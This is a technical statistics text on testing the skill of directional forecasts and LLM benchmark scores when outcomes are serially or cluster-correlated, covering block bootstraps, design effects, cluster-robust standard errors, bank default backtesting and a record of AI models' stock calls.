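Short blocks cut off dependence at every join. Long blocks preserve more of it, but there are fewer of them to draw from. The cost of short blocks can be calculated exactly, because for a hit rate the circular bootstrap is nearly the same thing as a Newey–West standard error. If $\bar h_i$ is the hit rate in the block that starts at call $i$, the variance of the resampled hit rate is

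$$\frac{L}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\bar h_i-\bar h)^2 .$$

With blocks of length $L$, the circular block bootstrap variance of a hit rate uses the same sliding-window calculation as the Newey–West estimate with $L-1$ lags, except that blocks wrap from the end of the series to the start instead of extending past both ends. The formula therefore directly gives the variance that thousands of resamples would approximate. The bootstrap is more useful for statistics that have no simple variance formula or have a skewed distribution.

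Blocks as long as the horizon therefore understate the variance, just as 19 lags do for 20-day forecasts. The next table shows this effect for 250 constant 20-day calls, assuming independent normal returns. It also includes the further understatement that comes from measuring deviations from the record's own hit rate.

| Block length | Whole blocks in 250 days | Average $V$ | Standard error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
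| 1 | 250 | 1.0 | 3.2 points |
| 10 | 25 | 6.0 | 7.7 points |
| 20 | 12 | 8.8 | 9.4 points |
| 40 | 6 | 9.8 | 9.9 points |
| 80 | 3 | 8.6 | 9.3 points |
| True value | | 14.3 | 11.9 points |

No block length gives an estimate close to the true standard error. Beyond about 40 days, the estimate gets worse as blocks get longer, because each block covers so much of the record that its hit rate can't differ much from the overall one. With 20-day blocks, a nominal 95% interval runs from about 40% to 76%, and intervals built this way would contain the true hit rate only about 86% of the time.

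The variance estimate is also noisy, with a typical relative error of about $\sqrt{4L/3n}$, or a third for blocks of 20. The 231 overlapping blocks all come from about 12 separate stretches of the market. No resample will contain a bear market if the year didn't have one.

Politis and White's automatic rule, from 2004, chooses the block length that minimizes the expected squared error of the variance estimate. With autocorrelations $\rho_k$, blocks of length $L$ lower $V$ by about $G/L$, where $G=2\sum k\rho_k$. Adding the square of this bias to the variance of the estimate and minimizing the total gives, for the circular bootstrap,

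$$L=\left(\frac{3}{2}\cdot\frac{G^2}{V^2}\,n\right)^{1/3}.$$

In practice the evaluator has to estimate $G$ and $V$ from the record. For 20-day calls, the true values are $G = 90$ and $V = 14.6$, and with these the rule gives blocks of about 24 days for one year of data and 52 days for ten years. With 24-day blocks, the standard error would still be about 19% too small. Longer blocks would reduce this bias but make the estimate noisier, and the rule balances the two. In a significance test, however, a standard error that is too small on average leads to false positives.

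In another approach, from Hall, Horowitz and Jing, the evaluator tries several block lengths on shorter stretches of the data, picks the one that performs best there, and scales it up for the full record. The cube root of $n$, a common shortcut for the block length, is far too short here, just as it gave too few Newey–West lags.

### A bootstrap test for directional forecasts

Blaskowitz and Herwartz developed a test that breaks the pairing in *Testing directional forecast value in the presence of serial correlation* (2008), published in a journal in 2014 as *Testing the value of directional forecasts in the presence of serial correlation*. The figures below come from the version in *A forecast evaluation of PCA-based adaptive forecasting schemes*, a thesis on European interest rates that includes the work as a chapter.

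Their statistic is the covariance between calls and outcomes divided by its HAC standard error. To find its distribution under the null hypothesis, they keep the outcomes in order and resample the calls in circular blocks. They divide each resampled covariance by a standard error calculated from the same resample, with a correction factor. Noise in the standard error therefore contributes to the variation in the resampled statistics, as it does for the original statistic, which matters most in small samples.

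The simulations use the same kind of data as Pesaran and Timmermann's, with two categories and an autocorrelation of 0.8 in the underlying series. The table shows how often each test rejected a true null hypothesis at the nominal 5% level.

| Sample size | Chi-squared | Pesaran–Timmermann | HAC covariance test | Pesaran–Timmermann with lags | Block bootstrap |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 15.5% | 16.3% | 16.1% | 14.1% | 6.0% |
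| 50 | 19.8% | 20.4% | 15.2% | 9.2% | 4.3% |
| 100 | 21.9% | 22.0% | 12.9% | 5.6% | 5.1% |
| 500 | 23.9% | 24.0% | 9.7% | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| 1,000 | 24.2% | 24.2% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 4.5% |

The bootstrap is the only one of these tests whose false-positive rate stays close to 5% at every sample size, but it has lower power. With 100 observations and a correlation of 0.5 between the two underlying series, the bootstrap detected the relation 43% of the time and the Pesaran–Timmermann test with lags 57%, after adjusting for their different false-positive rates. With 100 or more observations, the test with lags is probably the better choice for this simple kind of dependence.

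Fisher's exact test, the basis of the Henriksson–Merton test, did even worse than the others, rejecting in 51% of samples of 20. But it also rejected in 17% of samples of 20 without any serial correlation. That should be impossible, because the exact test keeps its level for every combination of totals and therefore on average. One possible explanation is the mistake in Birbeck and Cliff's calculation, which leaves the observed count out of the tail. With 20 observations split evenly, that mistake would raise the size of a two-sided 5% test to 18%. Dependence does cause a problem, but these figures exaggerate it for Fisher's test.

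Blaskowitz and Herwartz then tested 1,778 daily forecasts of the two-year Euribor swap rate, a euro-area interest rate, from 2000 to 2007. The outcomes had a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.61 at a horizon of five days, 0.75 at ten and 0.80 at fifteen. The arcsine formula for independent normal changes fits these real outcomes quite well, giving 0.59, 0.71 and 0.77. The calls were even more persistent, with autocorrelations of up to 0.93.

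The paper compared three forecasting methods at each horizon. For the nine combinations of method and horizon with overlapping windows, the conventional tests all found predictive value at the 1% level, but the bootstrap found it in only four, even at the looser 5% level. For one-day forecasts, where the outcomes had almost no autocorrelation, the bootstrap and the conventional tests mostly agreed.

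The second application has only 50 monthly forecasts for each of three European stock indexes, ending in January 2005. The table gives approximate p-values.

| Index | Horizon | Chi-squared | Pesaran–Timmermann with lags | Block bootstrap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Germany | 3 months | 17% | over 20% | over 20% |
| Italy | 3 months | 2% | over 20% | 9% |
| Norway | 3 months | 3% | over 20% | over 20% |
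| Germany | 6 months | 9% | 9% | 12% |
| Italy | 6 months | 1% | over 20% | 16% |
| Norway | 6 months | 1% | 1% | 4% |

Four of the six results look significant without a correction, but only the six-month forecasts for Norway remain significant with the bootstrap. Even that result deserves some caution, because fifty monthly forecasts of six-month returns cover 55 months, or only nine non-overlapping windows. The blocks were four months long, shorter than the six-month forecast period, though blocks of two or six months led to the same conclusions.

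### Bootstrapping a trading profit

A hit rate gives a small market move the same weight as a crash. Anatolyev and Gerko's test, from 2005, uses profits instead. Suppose a trader buys whenever the forecast return is positive or zero and sells short whenever it is negative, so that $x_t$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and the profit in each period is $x_t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the return. The test compares the average profit with that of someone who buys equally often but at random times:

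$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}x_t r_t-\bar x\,\bar r .$$

Replacing the return with its sign gives the numerator of the Pesaran–Timmermann test, apart from a factor of two. Both tests divide by standard errors that assume independence.

Liu, Bu and colleagues, in *Are financial returns really predictable out-of-sample?*, develop block-bootstrap versions of both tests. They draw moving blocks of forecast–return pairs and calculate the statistic for each resample. Keeping the pairs together also preserves any forecasting skill, so they subtract the original difference from each resampled difference before dividing by the standard error. The p-value is the share of resampled statistics that exceed the original. The standard error formula still assumes independence, but it is the same for the original and resampled statistics, and the blocks preserve serial dependence, so the spread of the resampled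 statistics reflects it.

In simulations with 250 periods and clustered volatility, the ordinary Anatolyev–Gerko test rejected a true null hypothesis 8.3% of the time at the 5% level, compared with 5.1% for the version with blocks of five. The bootstrap tests also detected weakly predictable returns more often. With 1,000 periods, they raised the detection rate from 40% to 53% for the profit test and from 29% to 40% for the directional test.

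These simulations provide little evidence about how the tests handle serial dependence. In the designs that Liu and colleagues used to measure size, returns had no autocorrelation and forecasts were for one period ahead, so there was no serial correlation for the blocks to correct. Blocks of length one, which amount to the ordinary bootstrap, gave detection rates of 50% and 38%, so most of the gain came from bootstrapping itself rather than from using longer blocks. Measuring how well these tests handle overlapping windows would require a simulation that includes them.

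Liu and colleagues applied the profit test to monthly forecasts of the S&P 500 from 1967 to 2012. Combined forecasts from several models had significantly smaller squared errors than the historical average return, but none of the combinations earned a significant trading profit. Two of the 36 individual models did, which is about as many as chance alone would produce if the threshold was 5%.

Statistical offices revise economic figures after first publishing them, which can create a further problem when forecasts rely on those figures. Gonçalves, McCracken and Yao (2024), in *Bootstrapping out-of-sample predictability tests with real-time data*, developed a block bootstrap that allows for regular revisions, and reported that it had satisfactory size and power even in modest samples.

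### Thirty-six months of factor rankings

A block bootstrap can also make a result look *more* significant, as it did in a recent test of a language model. In *Leakage-Aware Benchmarking of LLM Forecasting* (Guan and Chen, 2026), a system built on a small open model ranked seven investment styles, such as value and momentum, by their expected returns once a month for 36 months, from April 2023 to March 2026. The monthly score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual order, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and averages zero for random ones. The system averaged 0.131.

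| Resampling method | 95% interval for the average |
|---|---:|
| Single months | −0.02 to 0.28 |
| Blocks of 3 months | 0.01 to 0.27 |
| Blocks of 6 months | 0.04 to 0.23 |

Only the first interval includes zero. Guan and Chen also ran a permutation test that randomly reverses the sign of each month's score, reasoning that an unskilled forecaster is as likely to score 0.3 as −0.3. The test gave a p-value of 0.11.

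The block intervals are narrower because the monthly scores had an autocorrelation of −0.14 between neighbouring months. If good months really tend to follow bad ones, they partly cancel out and the average is more precise than the ordinary formula implies. But with 36 months, an estimated autocorrelation has a standard error of about 0.17, so the true value could easily be zero. The paper on false discovery rates found hardly any autocorrelation in the returns of twenty major US factors, which makes strong dependence between months less likely here.

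The lag-one correlation doesn't explain most of the narrowing either. With six-month blocks, it would shrink the interval by about 12%, but the actual interval is 38% narrower than the ordinary one. The rest comes from correlations at longer lags and from the small number of blocks, since thirty-six months contain only six separate six-month blocks. Even if the months were independent, the block estimate of the variance would be about 14% too low on average, with a typical error of nearly half its value.

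The fixed-b critical values from the previous section allow for some of this uncertainty. They widen the three-month interval to about −0.01 to 0.28, which includes zero, and the six-month interval to about 0.01 to 0.25, which barely excludes it. Since there is no clear reason to expect negative dependence, the ordinary interval and the permutation test are safer to rely on. Guan and Chen also treat the evidence as underpowered and don't present it as a discovery. They use the block intervals only to argue that serial dependence has not inflated the result.

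The system's recommendations raise a different concern about dependence, over years. Each month it wrote a rule for adjusting the scores, and 25 of the 30 rules with a clear recommendation raised the score for value stocks. Much of the record may therefore reflect the same bet on value stocks, repeated. If value stocks have good and bad spells that last several years, 36 months may contain only one such spell, and resampling those months can't show how the system would do in a different one.

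## Test items that share a topic, source or event

HAC standard errors and block resampling both assume that outcomes close together in time are more strongly related than outcomes far apart. The order of questions in a benchmark is usually arbitrary, so question 17 may be about the same text as question 18 or question 900.

If a benchmark has 100 passages with ten questions on each, and a model's hits on two questions about the same passage have a correlation of 0.1, the true variance inflation is 1.9. When the file lists the questions passage by passage, a Newey–West estimate with nine lags gives a $V$ of about 1.6. When the file is shuffled, the estimate falls to about 1.01, because neighbouring questions now rarely share a passage. Shuffling doesn't change the answers or the hit rate, yet it changes the correction, and the block bootstrap has the same problem.

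When items have no time order, clusters take the place of blocks. A cluster is a group of items that are likely to be correlated because they share a source, topic or event. Order within a cluster doesn't matter, and the method treats different clusters as independent.

### The design effect

The intracluster correlation (ICC) is the correlation between the scores of two items in the same cluster. It is also the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. If a model has a 66% chance of answering a question correctly for half of the passages and a 34% chance for the other half, the ICC is about 0.1.

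With $n$ items in clusters of $m$, each item has $m-1$ partners, and its covariance with each of them is $\sigma^2\,\mathrm{ICC}$. The variance of the number of hits is therefore

$$n\sigma^2+n(m-1)\,\sigma^2\,\mathrm{ICC},$$

and dividing by the binomial term $n\sigma^2$ gives

$$V=1+(m-1)\,\mathrm{ICC}.$$

Survey statisticians call $V$ the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling and applies it to classifiers that label several texts by the same person. With an ICC of 0.1, $V$ is 1.9 for clusters of ten and 3.4 for clusters of 25.

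As $m$ grows, the effective sample size approaches a limit, the number of clusters divided by the ICC. With an ICC of 0.1, questions on 100 passages can never be worth more than 1,000 independent questions, however many are added to each passage. The limit is much lower when the items are repeated answers to one question. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models rated each item ten times. The ICC was between 0.50 and 0.93, so the ten ratings were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

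*Who Gets Named* (2026) measured how often language models name individuals in their answers. Four models answered each of 120 prompts five times, giving 2,400 answers. The ICC within prompts was 0.258, so the design effect was 5.90 and the effective sample size was 407. The study also found that when comparing two groups of prompts, such as prompts in two languages, a single estimate across both groups overstates the design effect because it counts the real difference between them as clustering. In one language comparison, the design effect was 5.35 when estimated across both groups and 3.83 when estimated within each group.

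### Standard errors from cluster totals

An evaluator doesn't need to know the ICC or have clusters of equal size. The cluster-robust standard error comes directly from the scores:

1. Subtract the overall hit rate from each score.
2. Add up these deviations within each cluster.
3. Square each cluster's total and add up the squares.
4. Take the square root and divide by $n$.

In symbols, with $h_{ic}$ for the score on item $i$ in cluster $c$,

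$$SE=\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_{i}(h_{ic}-\bar h)\Big)^2}.$$

Suppose a model answers three questions on each of four passages and gets 3, 3, 2 and 0 right. Its hit rate is 8/12, or an average of 2 correct answers per passage, and the passages differ from that average by 1, 1, 0 and −2. The squares of these differences sum to 6, so the clustered standard error is $\sqrt6/12$, or about 20 percentage points. The binomial formula gives about 14 percentage points. If hits and misses are unrelated within passages, the two formulas give about the same answer on average.

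In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) brought this method from the social sciences to language-model benchmarks. The table shows the results for Anthropic models on three of these benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM has the same mathematics problems in ten languages. The last two columns are calculated from the ratio of the standard errors.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | $V$ | Effective sample size |
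|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 9.3 | 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.2 | 2,890 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 3.5 | 710 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but provides less information about a model's average score. Miller concludes that Meta's published confidence intervals for Llama 3 models on reading-comprehension benchmarks were probably too narrow.

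The cluster bootstrap is an alternative that also works for statistics without a simple variance formula:

1. List the clusters.
2. Draw as many clusters as there are in the benchmark, at random and with replacement.
3. Include every item in each drawn cluster, as many times as the cluster was drawn.
4. Calculate the hit rate of the new sample.
5. Repeat several thousand times, and use the spread of the results as with the block bootstrap.

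*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides software that does this. Resampling *within* clusters instead measures a different kind of uncertainty. According to *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Anthropic has labelled some results "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". If that means that every problem appears in every resample, the error bars reflect only the variation between repeated answers to the same problem, not the uncertainty from the choice of problems.

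### Loan defaults in the same economy

Bank supervisors have worked on correlated binomial tests for more than twenty years. A bank assigns each group of borrowers a probability of default, and the supervisor checks whether too many defaulted for that probability to be right. The binomial test treats each borrower as an independent trial, but a recession can cause many of them to default at once.

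The Basel Committee's *Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems* (2005) models this with a single common factor. The value of borrower $i$'s assets is

$$R_i=\sqrt{\rho}\,X+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon_i,$$

where $X$ is the state of the economy, $\varepsilon_i$ is the borrower's own luck, and both are standard normal. The borrower defaults if $R_i$ falls below a threshold. The asset correlation $\rho$ produces a much smaller correlation between the defaults themselves, which is the ICC.

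The next table shows how many defaults it takes to reject a stated default probability of 1% at the 1% level.

| Asset correlation | ICC of defaults | Defaults needed, 1,000 borrowers | Defaults needed, 10,000 borrowers |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0% | 19 | 125 |
| 5% | 0.41% | 35 | 322 |
| 10% | 0.94% | 49 | 470 |
| 20% | 2.41% | 77 | 755 |

All 1,000 borrowers belong to one cluster, so $V$ is about 25 even though the ICC is only 2.41%. With an asset correlation of 20%, having ten times as many borrowers lowers the default rate needed for rejection just slightly, from 7.7% to 7.55%, because the larger group still experiences only one year of the economy.

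The working paper also charts what it calls the true size of the type I error for a test with a nominal level of 0.1%, and reports that it stays above 80%. The formula behind the chart instead gives the confidence level, which is one minus the type I error rate, so the test's actual size is up to about 20%, or 200 times the nominal level.

Allowing for correlation made a large difference when the binomial test was applied to real bank data. Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data*, tested the default probabilities that EU banks assigned to small and medium-sized companies. The ordinary binomial test indicated that these probabilities were too low for 16.7% of the exposures. When the test allowed for correlation between borrowers and from year to year, the share fell to between 2.9% and 3.5%.

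An oversized test rejects a true null hypothesis more often than its stated significance level. When a supervisor uses one to check banks, the error is at least cautious, because it flags too many of them. But in a test of forecasting skill, where the null hypothesis is that the forecaster has none, the test too often credits unskilled forecasters with skill.

The Basel figures also show that the design effect corrects the variance but not the shape of the distribution. With 1,000 borrowers and an asset correlation of 20%, a normal approximation with the correct variance would reject at about 47 defaults, but the correct threshold is 77. The distribution has a long right tail because a severe recession affects every borrower.

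This matters for safety tests that look for rare failures. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) studies tests in which evaluators try to provoke harmful responses. If a model responds harmfully to 1% of prompts, the chance that it passes 299 independent prompts is just under 5%. For AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts, the chance would be only 0.5% if the prompts were independent, so the set seems more than large enough.

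But if the failure rate varies between groups of similar prompts, following a beta distribution with a mean of 1% and an ICC of 0.1, the chance of a clean result is 2.6% with 52 groups of ten prompts and 8% with 20 groups of 26. Dividing 520 by the design effect of 3.5 for groups of 26, and treating the result as the number of independent prompts, would give 22%. For extreme counts like these, modelling the groups directly is better than relying on an effective sample size.

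### Economists who forecast the same interest rate

Greer (2003), in *Directional accuracy tests of long-term interest rate forecasts*, used binomial tests on one-year forecasts by *The Wall Street Journal*'s panel of economists. At the 5% level, few of the economists predicted the direction of long-term interest rates significantly better than chance, but the panel's pooled forecasts did.

Pooling can reveal skill that is too weak to show up in any one forecaster's record. It can also create false evidence of skill if each economist's call counts as a separate trial, because the same change in interest rates makes all the calls from one date right or wrong. With 30 economists and an ICC of 0.3, $V$ is 9.7, so the 30 calls carry about as much information as three independent ones. At that ICC, even an unlimited number of economists would provide no more information than 3.3 independent calls.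 Counting the majority's call on each date as a single trial removes this problem but leaves a very small sample, since the forecasts cover only about 15 separate years, from 1984 to 1998.

The pooled forecasts also showed value in the Henriksson–Merton and Pesaran–Timmermann tests, but those tests too assume independent trials. The panel's significant result is therefore convincing only if each date counted as one trial or the test was adjusted for the correlation between economists' forecasts.

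### Thousands of questions from 118 rules

*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can choose the right maintenance action when a monitoring system detects a fault in industrial equipment. The questions were generated automatically from 118 rules written by experts. The paper's analysis of clustering uses 5,180 of the questions, about 44 per rule.

The reported intraclass correlation within rules averages 0.896, which gives a design effect of about 40 and an effective sample size of about 130. For a model with a hit rate of 75%, the 95% confidence interval widens from ±1.2 to ±7.5 percentage points.

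Other figures in the paper suggest that this correction is too large. With clusters of equal size, the variance of the hit rates on individual rules should be

$$\sigma^2\left[\mathrm{ICC}+\frac{1-\mathrm{ICC}}{m}\right].$$

An ICC of 0.896 would give these hit rates a standard deviation of about 0.41, so a model would get nearly all or nearly none of the questions right on almost every rule. The actual standard deviation averages 0.222, which implies an ICC of 0.2 to 0.25, depending on the model's overall hit rate. Only 7.3% of rule-model pairs have a hit rate of exactly 0% or 100%.

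The reported ICC may describe averages rather than single questions. The variance of the rule averages is $0.222^2$, or 0.049. The paper puts the standard deviation expected from chance alone at about 0.07, which gives a variance of 0.005. Dividing 0.049 by the sum of 0.049 and 0.005 gives 0.91, close to the reported value. That ratio shows how reliably 44 questions measure a model's hit rate on a rule, but the design effect requires the correlation between two single questions.

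The intervals that De Silva and colleagues calculate from the rule averages support the lower figure. They are 3.2 times as wide as the ordinary intervals, which implies a $V$ of about 10 and an effective sample size of about 500. An interval of about 4 points either side is therefore more plausible than one of 7.5. De Silva and colleagues treat the design-effect interval as a looser bound and use the rule averages for their main table.

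The conclusion about the leading models doesn't depend on the ICC. A test that treats each rule as one observation gives a p-value of 0.51 for the difference between the top two, compared with 0.15 for a test that treats the questions as independent. No two of the four closest leading models differ significantly in the test by rule.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

Clustering often affects a comparison between two models less than a single model's hit rate. If a passage is hard for both models, its difficulty cancels out of the difference between their scores. *Who Gets Named* doesn't apply the design effect to comparisons between models because all four answered the same prompts. This is reasonable if the gap between two models is about the same on every prompt. But if one model is better on some prompts and worse on others, the score differences from repeated answers to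 the same prompt are still correlated.

For a comparison of two forecasters, the relevant intraclass correlation (ICC) is that of the differences between their losses on each item. An evaluator can calculate this ICC, or the cluster-robust standard error, from those differences. Using either to test whether the mean difference is zero gives a clustered version of the Diebold–Mariano test.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined the gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of one public leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Kotawala calls a gap unresolved if the benchmark is too small to detect a gap of that size with 80% power at the 5% level. Four of the nine gaps are unresolved if the questions are treated as independent, and six are unresolved if the questions are clustered by subject.

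| Ranks compared | Gap, points | ICC of differences | $V$ | Questions needed if independent | Questions needed with clusters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 and 5 | 6.61 | 0.036 | 31.5 | 432 | 13,621 |
| 5 and 6 | 1.88 | 0.0067 | 6.7 | 5,786 | 39,009 |

The ICCs are tiny, but they have a large effect because each subject has about 860 questions. A gap can be "unresolved" and still be statistically significant, though. With a normal approximation, the gap between ranks 4 and 5 has a p-value of about 0.8% after the correction. The correction matters more for the gap between ranks 5 and 6, where it raises the p-value from less than 0.01% to about 12%.

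Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six smaller language models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions and found almost no effect of clustering by subject. The standard error of a difference between two models was 1.30 points in a statistical model with subject effects and 1.28 in an ordinary paired test. But the statistical model treats each subject as equally easy or hard for all six language models, so the subject effects cancel out in every comparison. It can't detect a gap between language models that varies by subject, which is what Kotawala found. That would require a separate subject effect for each language model.

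### Deciding what counts as a cluster

Kotawala also tried other ways of grouping the questions. Random groups left four gaps unresolved, as expected. Splitting each subject in half left five, and grouping questions into quarters by difficulty left nine.

These results are not equally credible. The two halves of a subject are still related, so treating them as independent understates the variance. Grouping by difficulty overstates it, because Kotawala defined the groups by how often the same ten models answered correctly, and sorting items by their scores can create correlation. Clusters should be based on something known before the results, such as the source of the questions.

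One might instead keep grouping items until no correlation is left between clusters. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites Abadie and colleagues for a different principle. They argue that whether to cluster depends on how researchers sampled the data and assigned treatments, and that correlation within groups is not a sufficient reason by itself. If a benchmark's designers chose passages and then wrote several questions on each, the passage is the cluster. For forecasts, the cluster may be the event that decides several questions.

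By this principle, whether to cluster MMLU-Pro by subject depends on the claim being made. A researcher comparing two models on these 14 subjects can treat the subjects as fixed and needs to account only for the variation between questions within each subject. If the researcher wants to generalize to academic knowledge as a whole, the 14 subjects are a sample and should be treated as clusters.

### When there are few clusters

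Fourteen clusters are too few for the usual critical values to be reliable. Like the Newey–West estimate, the cluster-robust variance is too small on average because it uses deviations from the sample's own hit rate. With only one cluster, the deviations sum to zero, so the standard error is zero. A supervisor with one year of defaults therefore has to assume a correlation instead of estimating it.

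Didenko and colleagues cite Cameron and Miller's guideline of at least about 50 clusters. They add that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests at a nominal 5% level reject a true null hypothesis 8–12% of the time. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue similarly in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that standard errors based on the normal approximation are unreliable for small benchmarks with independent questions. When questions are clustered, a reliable standard error requires a large number of clusters, and a benchmark with thousands of questions may not have enough.

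A simple improvement is to multiply the variance by $G/(G-1)$, where $G$ is the number of clusters, and take critical values from Student's $t$ distribution with $G-1$ degrees of freedom. The two-sided 5% critical value is then 2.16 for 14 clusters and 2.78 for five. For MMLU-Pro, using the $t$ distribution alone raises the p-value for ranks 4 and 5 from 0.8% to about 2%. The method works best if the clusters are of similar size. If one subject supplies half of the questions, the data contain less information than the same number of similar-sized clusters would.

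An evaluator can also compare two models with the sign-reversing permutation test that Guan and Chen applied to monthly scores, replacing each month's score with a cluster's total score difference. The p-value is exact if, under the null hypothesis, the clusters are independent and each total is equally likely to be positive or negative. But with five clusters there are only 32 combinations of signs, so the two-sided p-value can't be below 6.25%.

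### Items that belong to two clusters

Each item in MGSM is a mathematics problem written in one of several languages. Miller clusters by problem, which allows for related errors when a model finds the same problem difficult in several languages. But a model that is weak in Swahili will also make related errors across many problems in that language, and clustering by problem ignores this.

Two-way clustering allows for both. The evaluator calculates the variance of the hit rate three times: clustered by problem, clustered by language, and clustered by the combination of the two. The two-way estimate is

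$$\hat V_{\text{problem}}+\hat V_{\text{language}}-\hat V_{\text{both}},$$

where each $\hat V$ is a squared standard error rather than a variance inflation. The subtraction is necessary because the first two terms both include the variance of each item. The result can be negative in small samples, like the equal-weight HAC estimate.

Clustering on a second dimension doesn't always improve the test. MGSM has 250 problems but only ten languages, so the estimate of the language term is very imprecise. If the claim is only about those ten languages, clustering by problem is enough. Stock forecasts can likewise be clustered by both company and date, although overlapping forecast windows also make outcomes on successive dates dependent.

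### Whether a fixed benchmark needs a standard error

Some evaluators would object that none of this is necessary. Nobody drew MMLU-Pro's questions at random from a larger collection, and every model answers all 12,032 of them. If the benchmark is the whole population, the hit rate has no sampling error. Kotawala accepts this reasoning and says the gap between two models on exactly these items is then a fixed quantity that needs no hypothesis test.

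Miller replies that the score is meant to measure an underlying skill, so he treats the questions as a random draw from an unseen "super-population" of questions that the benchmark could have contained. People who cite a mathematics score usually care about problems outside the benchmark too, and the standard error measures the uncertainty in using the score to estimate performance on that wider set.

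A model's score on a fixed benchmark is still uncertain, because the model can answer the same question differently each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this prediction noise, and calls the uncertainty from the choice of questions data noise. In an example from Miller, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. With one answer per question, prediction noise accounts for two-thirds of the variance and data noise for one-third. Asking each question many times removes the prediction noise but not the data noise.

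Clustering of questions affects data noise, the error that comes from sampling the questions. If a claim concerns only the questions in the benchmark, and the model answers each one separately, then clustering by topic or passage adds nothing to the standard error. A claim about a larger population of questions does require a clustered standard error, but it also assumes that the benchmark's questions were sampled from that population. Benchmark developers often choose questions because they are convenient to collect or hard for current models, and a clustered standard error can't correct for that selection.

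The objection is much weaker for forecasts. An investor or policymaker consults a forecasting record to learn how the forecaster will do on future events, so the past outcomes can't be the whole population of interest.

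## Checking a record of AI stock calls with overlapping windows

Daily stock calls by language models are dependent in two ways. Calls on different stocks share a date, and calls on nearby dates share part of the same return window. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) analyses a record of such calls. From February to November 2026, Zhang's own trading system collected daily calls from three models (Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, and DeepSeek) on 24 large US stocks, mostly technology companies. A Buy is a hit if the stock is higher 20 ledger rows (about one trading month) later, and a Sell is a hit if it is lower.

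| Model | Scored calls | Hit rate | $z$ against 50% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude | 930 | 54.0% | 2.4 |
| Gemini | 603 | 53.6% | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek | 641 | 56.0% | 3.0 |

All three models pass a one-sided binomial test at the 5% level. Pooling the 2,174 calls gives a hit rate of 54.5% and a $z$ of 4.2.

### Models that nearly always say Buy

Claude said Buy in 98% of its calls, so its hit rate mostly reflects how often these stocks rose. Zhang labels a date "after a fall" if the Nasdaq-100 index fell over the previous 20 rows, and "calm" otherwise. The 24 stocks rose in 53.2% of the windows that began on calm dates and 61.9% of those that began after a fall.

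The next table applies the Pesaran–Timmermann luck rate within each type of market. It leaves out the first 20 trading days because they have no earlier window to classify them by.

| Model | Calls | Hit rate | Luck rate | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude | 879 | 53.9% | 56.5% | −2.5 points |
| Gemini | 544 | 54.6% | 55.1% | −0.5 points |
| DeepSeek | 609 | 57.8% | 52.7% | +5.0 points |

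Claude and Gemini did no better than random picks with the same share of Buy calls. DeepSeek, which made Sell calls more than a quarter of the time, beat its luck rate with a binomial $z$ of about 2.5. But the table leaves out the first 20 days, when DeepSeek got only 7 of 32 calls right. If the luck rate was similar then, including those days would reduce the gap to about 3 points and $z$ to about 1.7.

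### About eight separate windows

Claude's 930 calls fall on 160 dates, which contain only eight non-overlapping 20-day windows. If all 24 stocks always rose and fell together, the calls would carry no more information than one call a day on the index. By the arcsine formula for constant calls, those 160 daily calls are equivalent to about 11 independent trials, which gives a standard error of 15 percentage points.

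Stocks don't move perfectly together, so the true figure is better than that. Suppose Claude spread its calls evenly over the stocks and dates, and hits on two different stocks have a correlation of one-third, about what normally distributed returns with a correlation of 0.5 would produce. The effective sample size is then about 30 and the standard error 9 points. Even if different stocks were unrelated, repeated calls on the same stock would still overlap, making the standard error 3.4 points instead of the binomial 1.6. Claude's 54.0% would then be only 1.2 standard errors above 50%.

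DeepSeek's calls changed more often, so their variance inflation is probably lower, but the published totals are not enough to calculate it. A $V$ of 1.6 would make DeepSeek's $z$ of 2.5 insignificant in a two-sided test.

Zhang reports hit rates in each type of market with Wilson intervals, a standard confidence interval for a binomial proportion, and labels the intervals descriptive because "they ignore the overlap of windows". This caveat matters most for GT-2, a rule that combines the three models' calls using ideas from game theory. GT-2 was right on 80.5% of its 41 calls after a fall. The Wilson interval runs from 66% to 90%, entirely above the base rate of 61.9%, but a $V$ of only 2 would widen it to run from 59% to 92%, which includes the base rate.

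### Three models that count as one

Pooling the models adds little evidence if they are right and wrong together. On the 177 combinations of stock and date where all three made a call and the outcome is known, their errors had an average correlation of 0.96. By the design effect for a cluster of three, the effective number of voters is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{3}{1+2\rho}=\frac{3}{2.92}\approx1.03.$$

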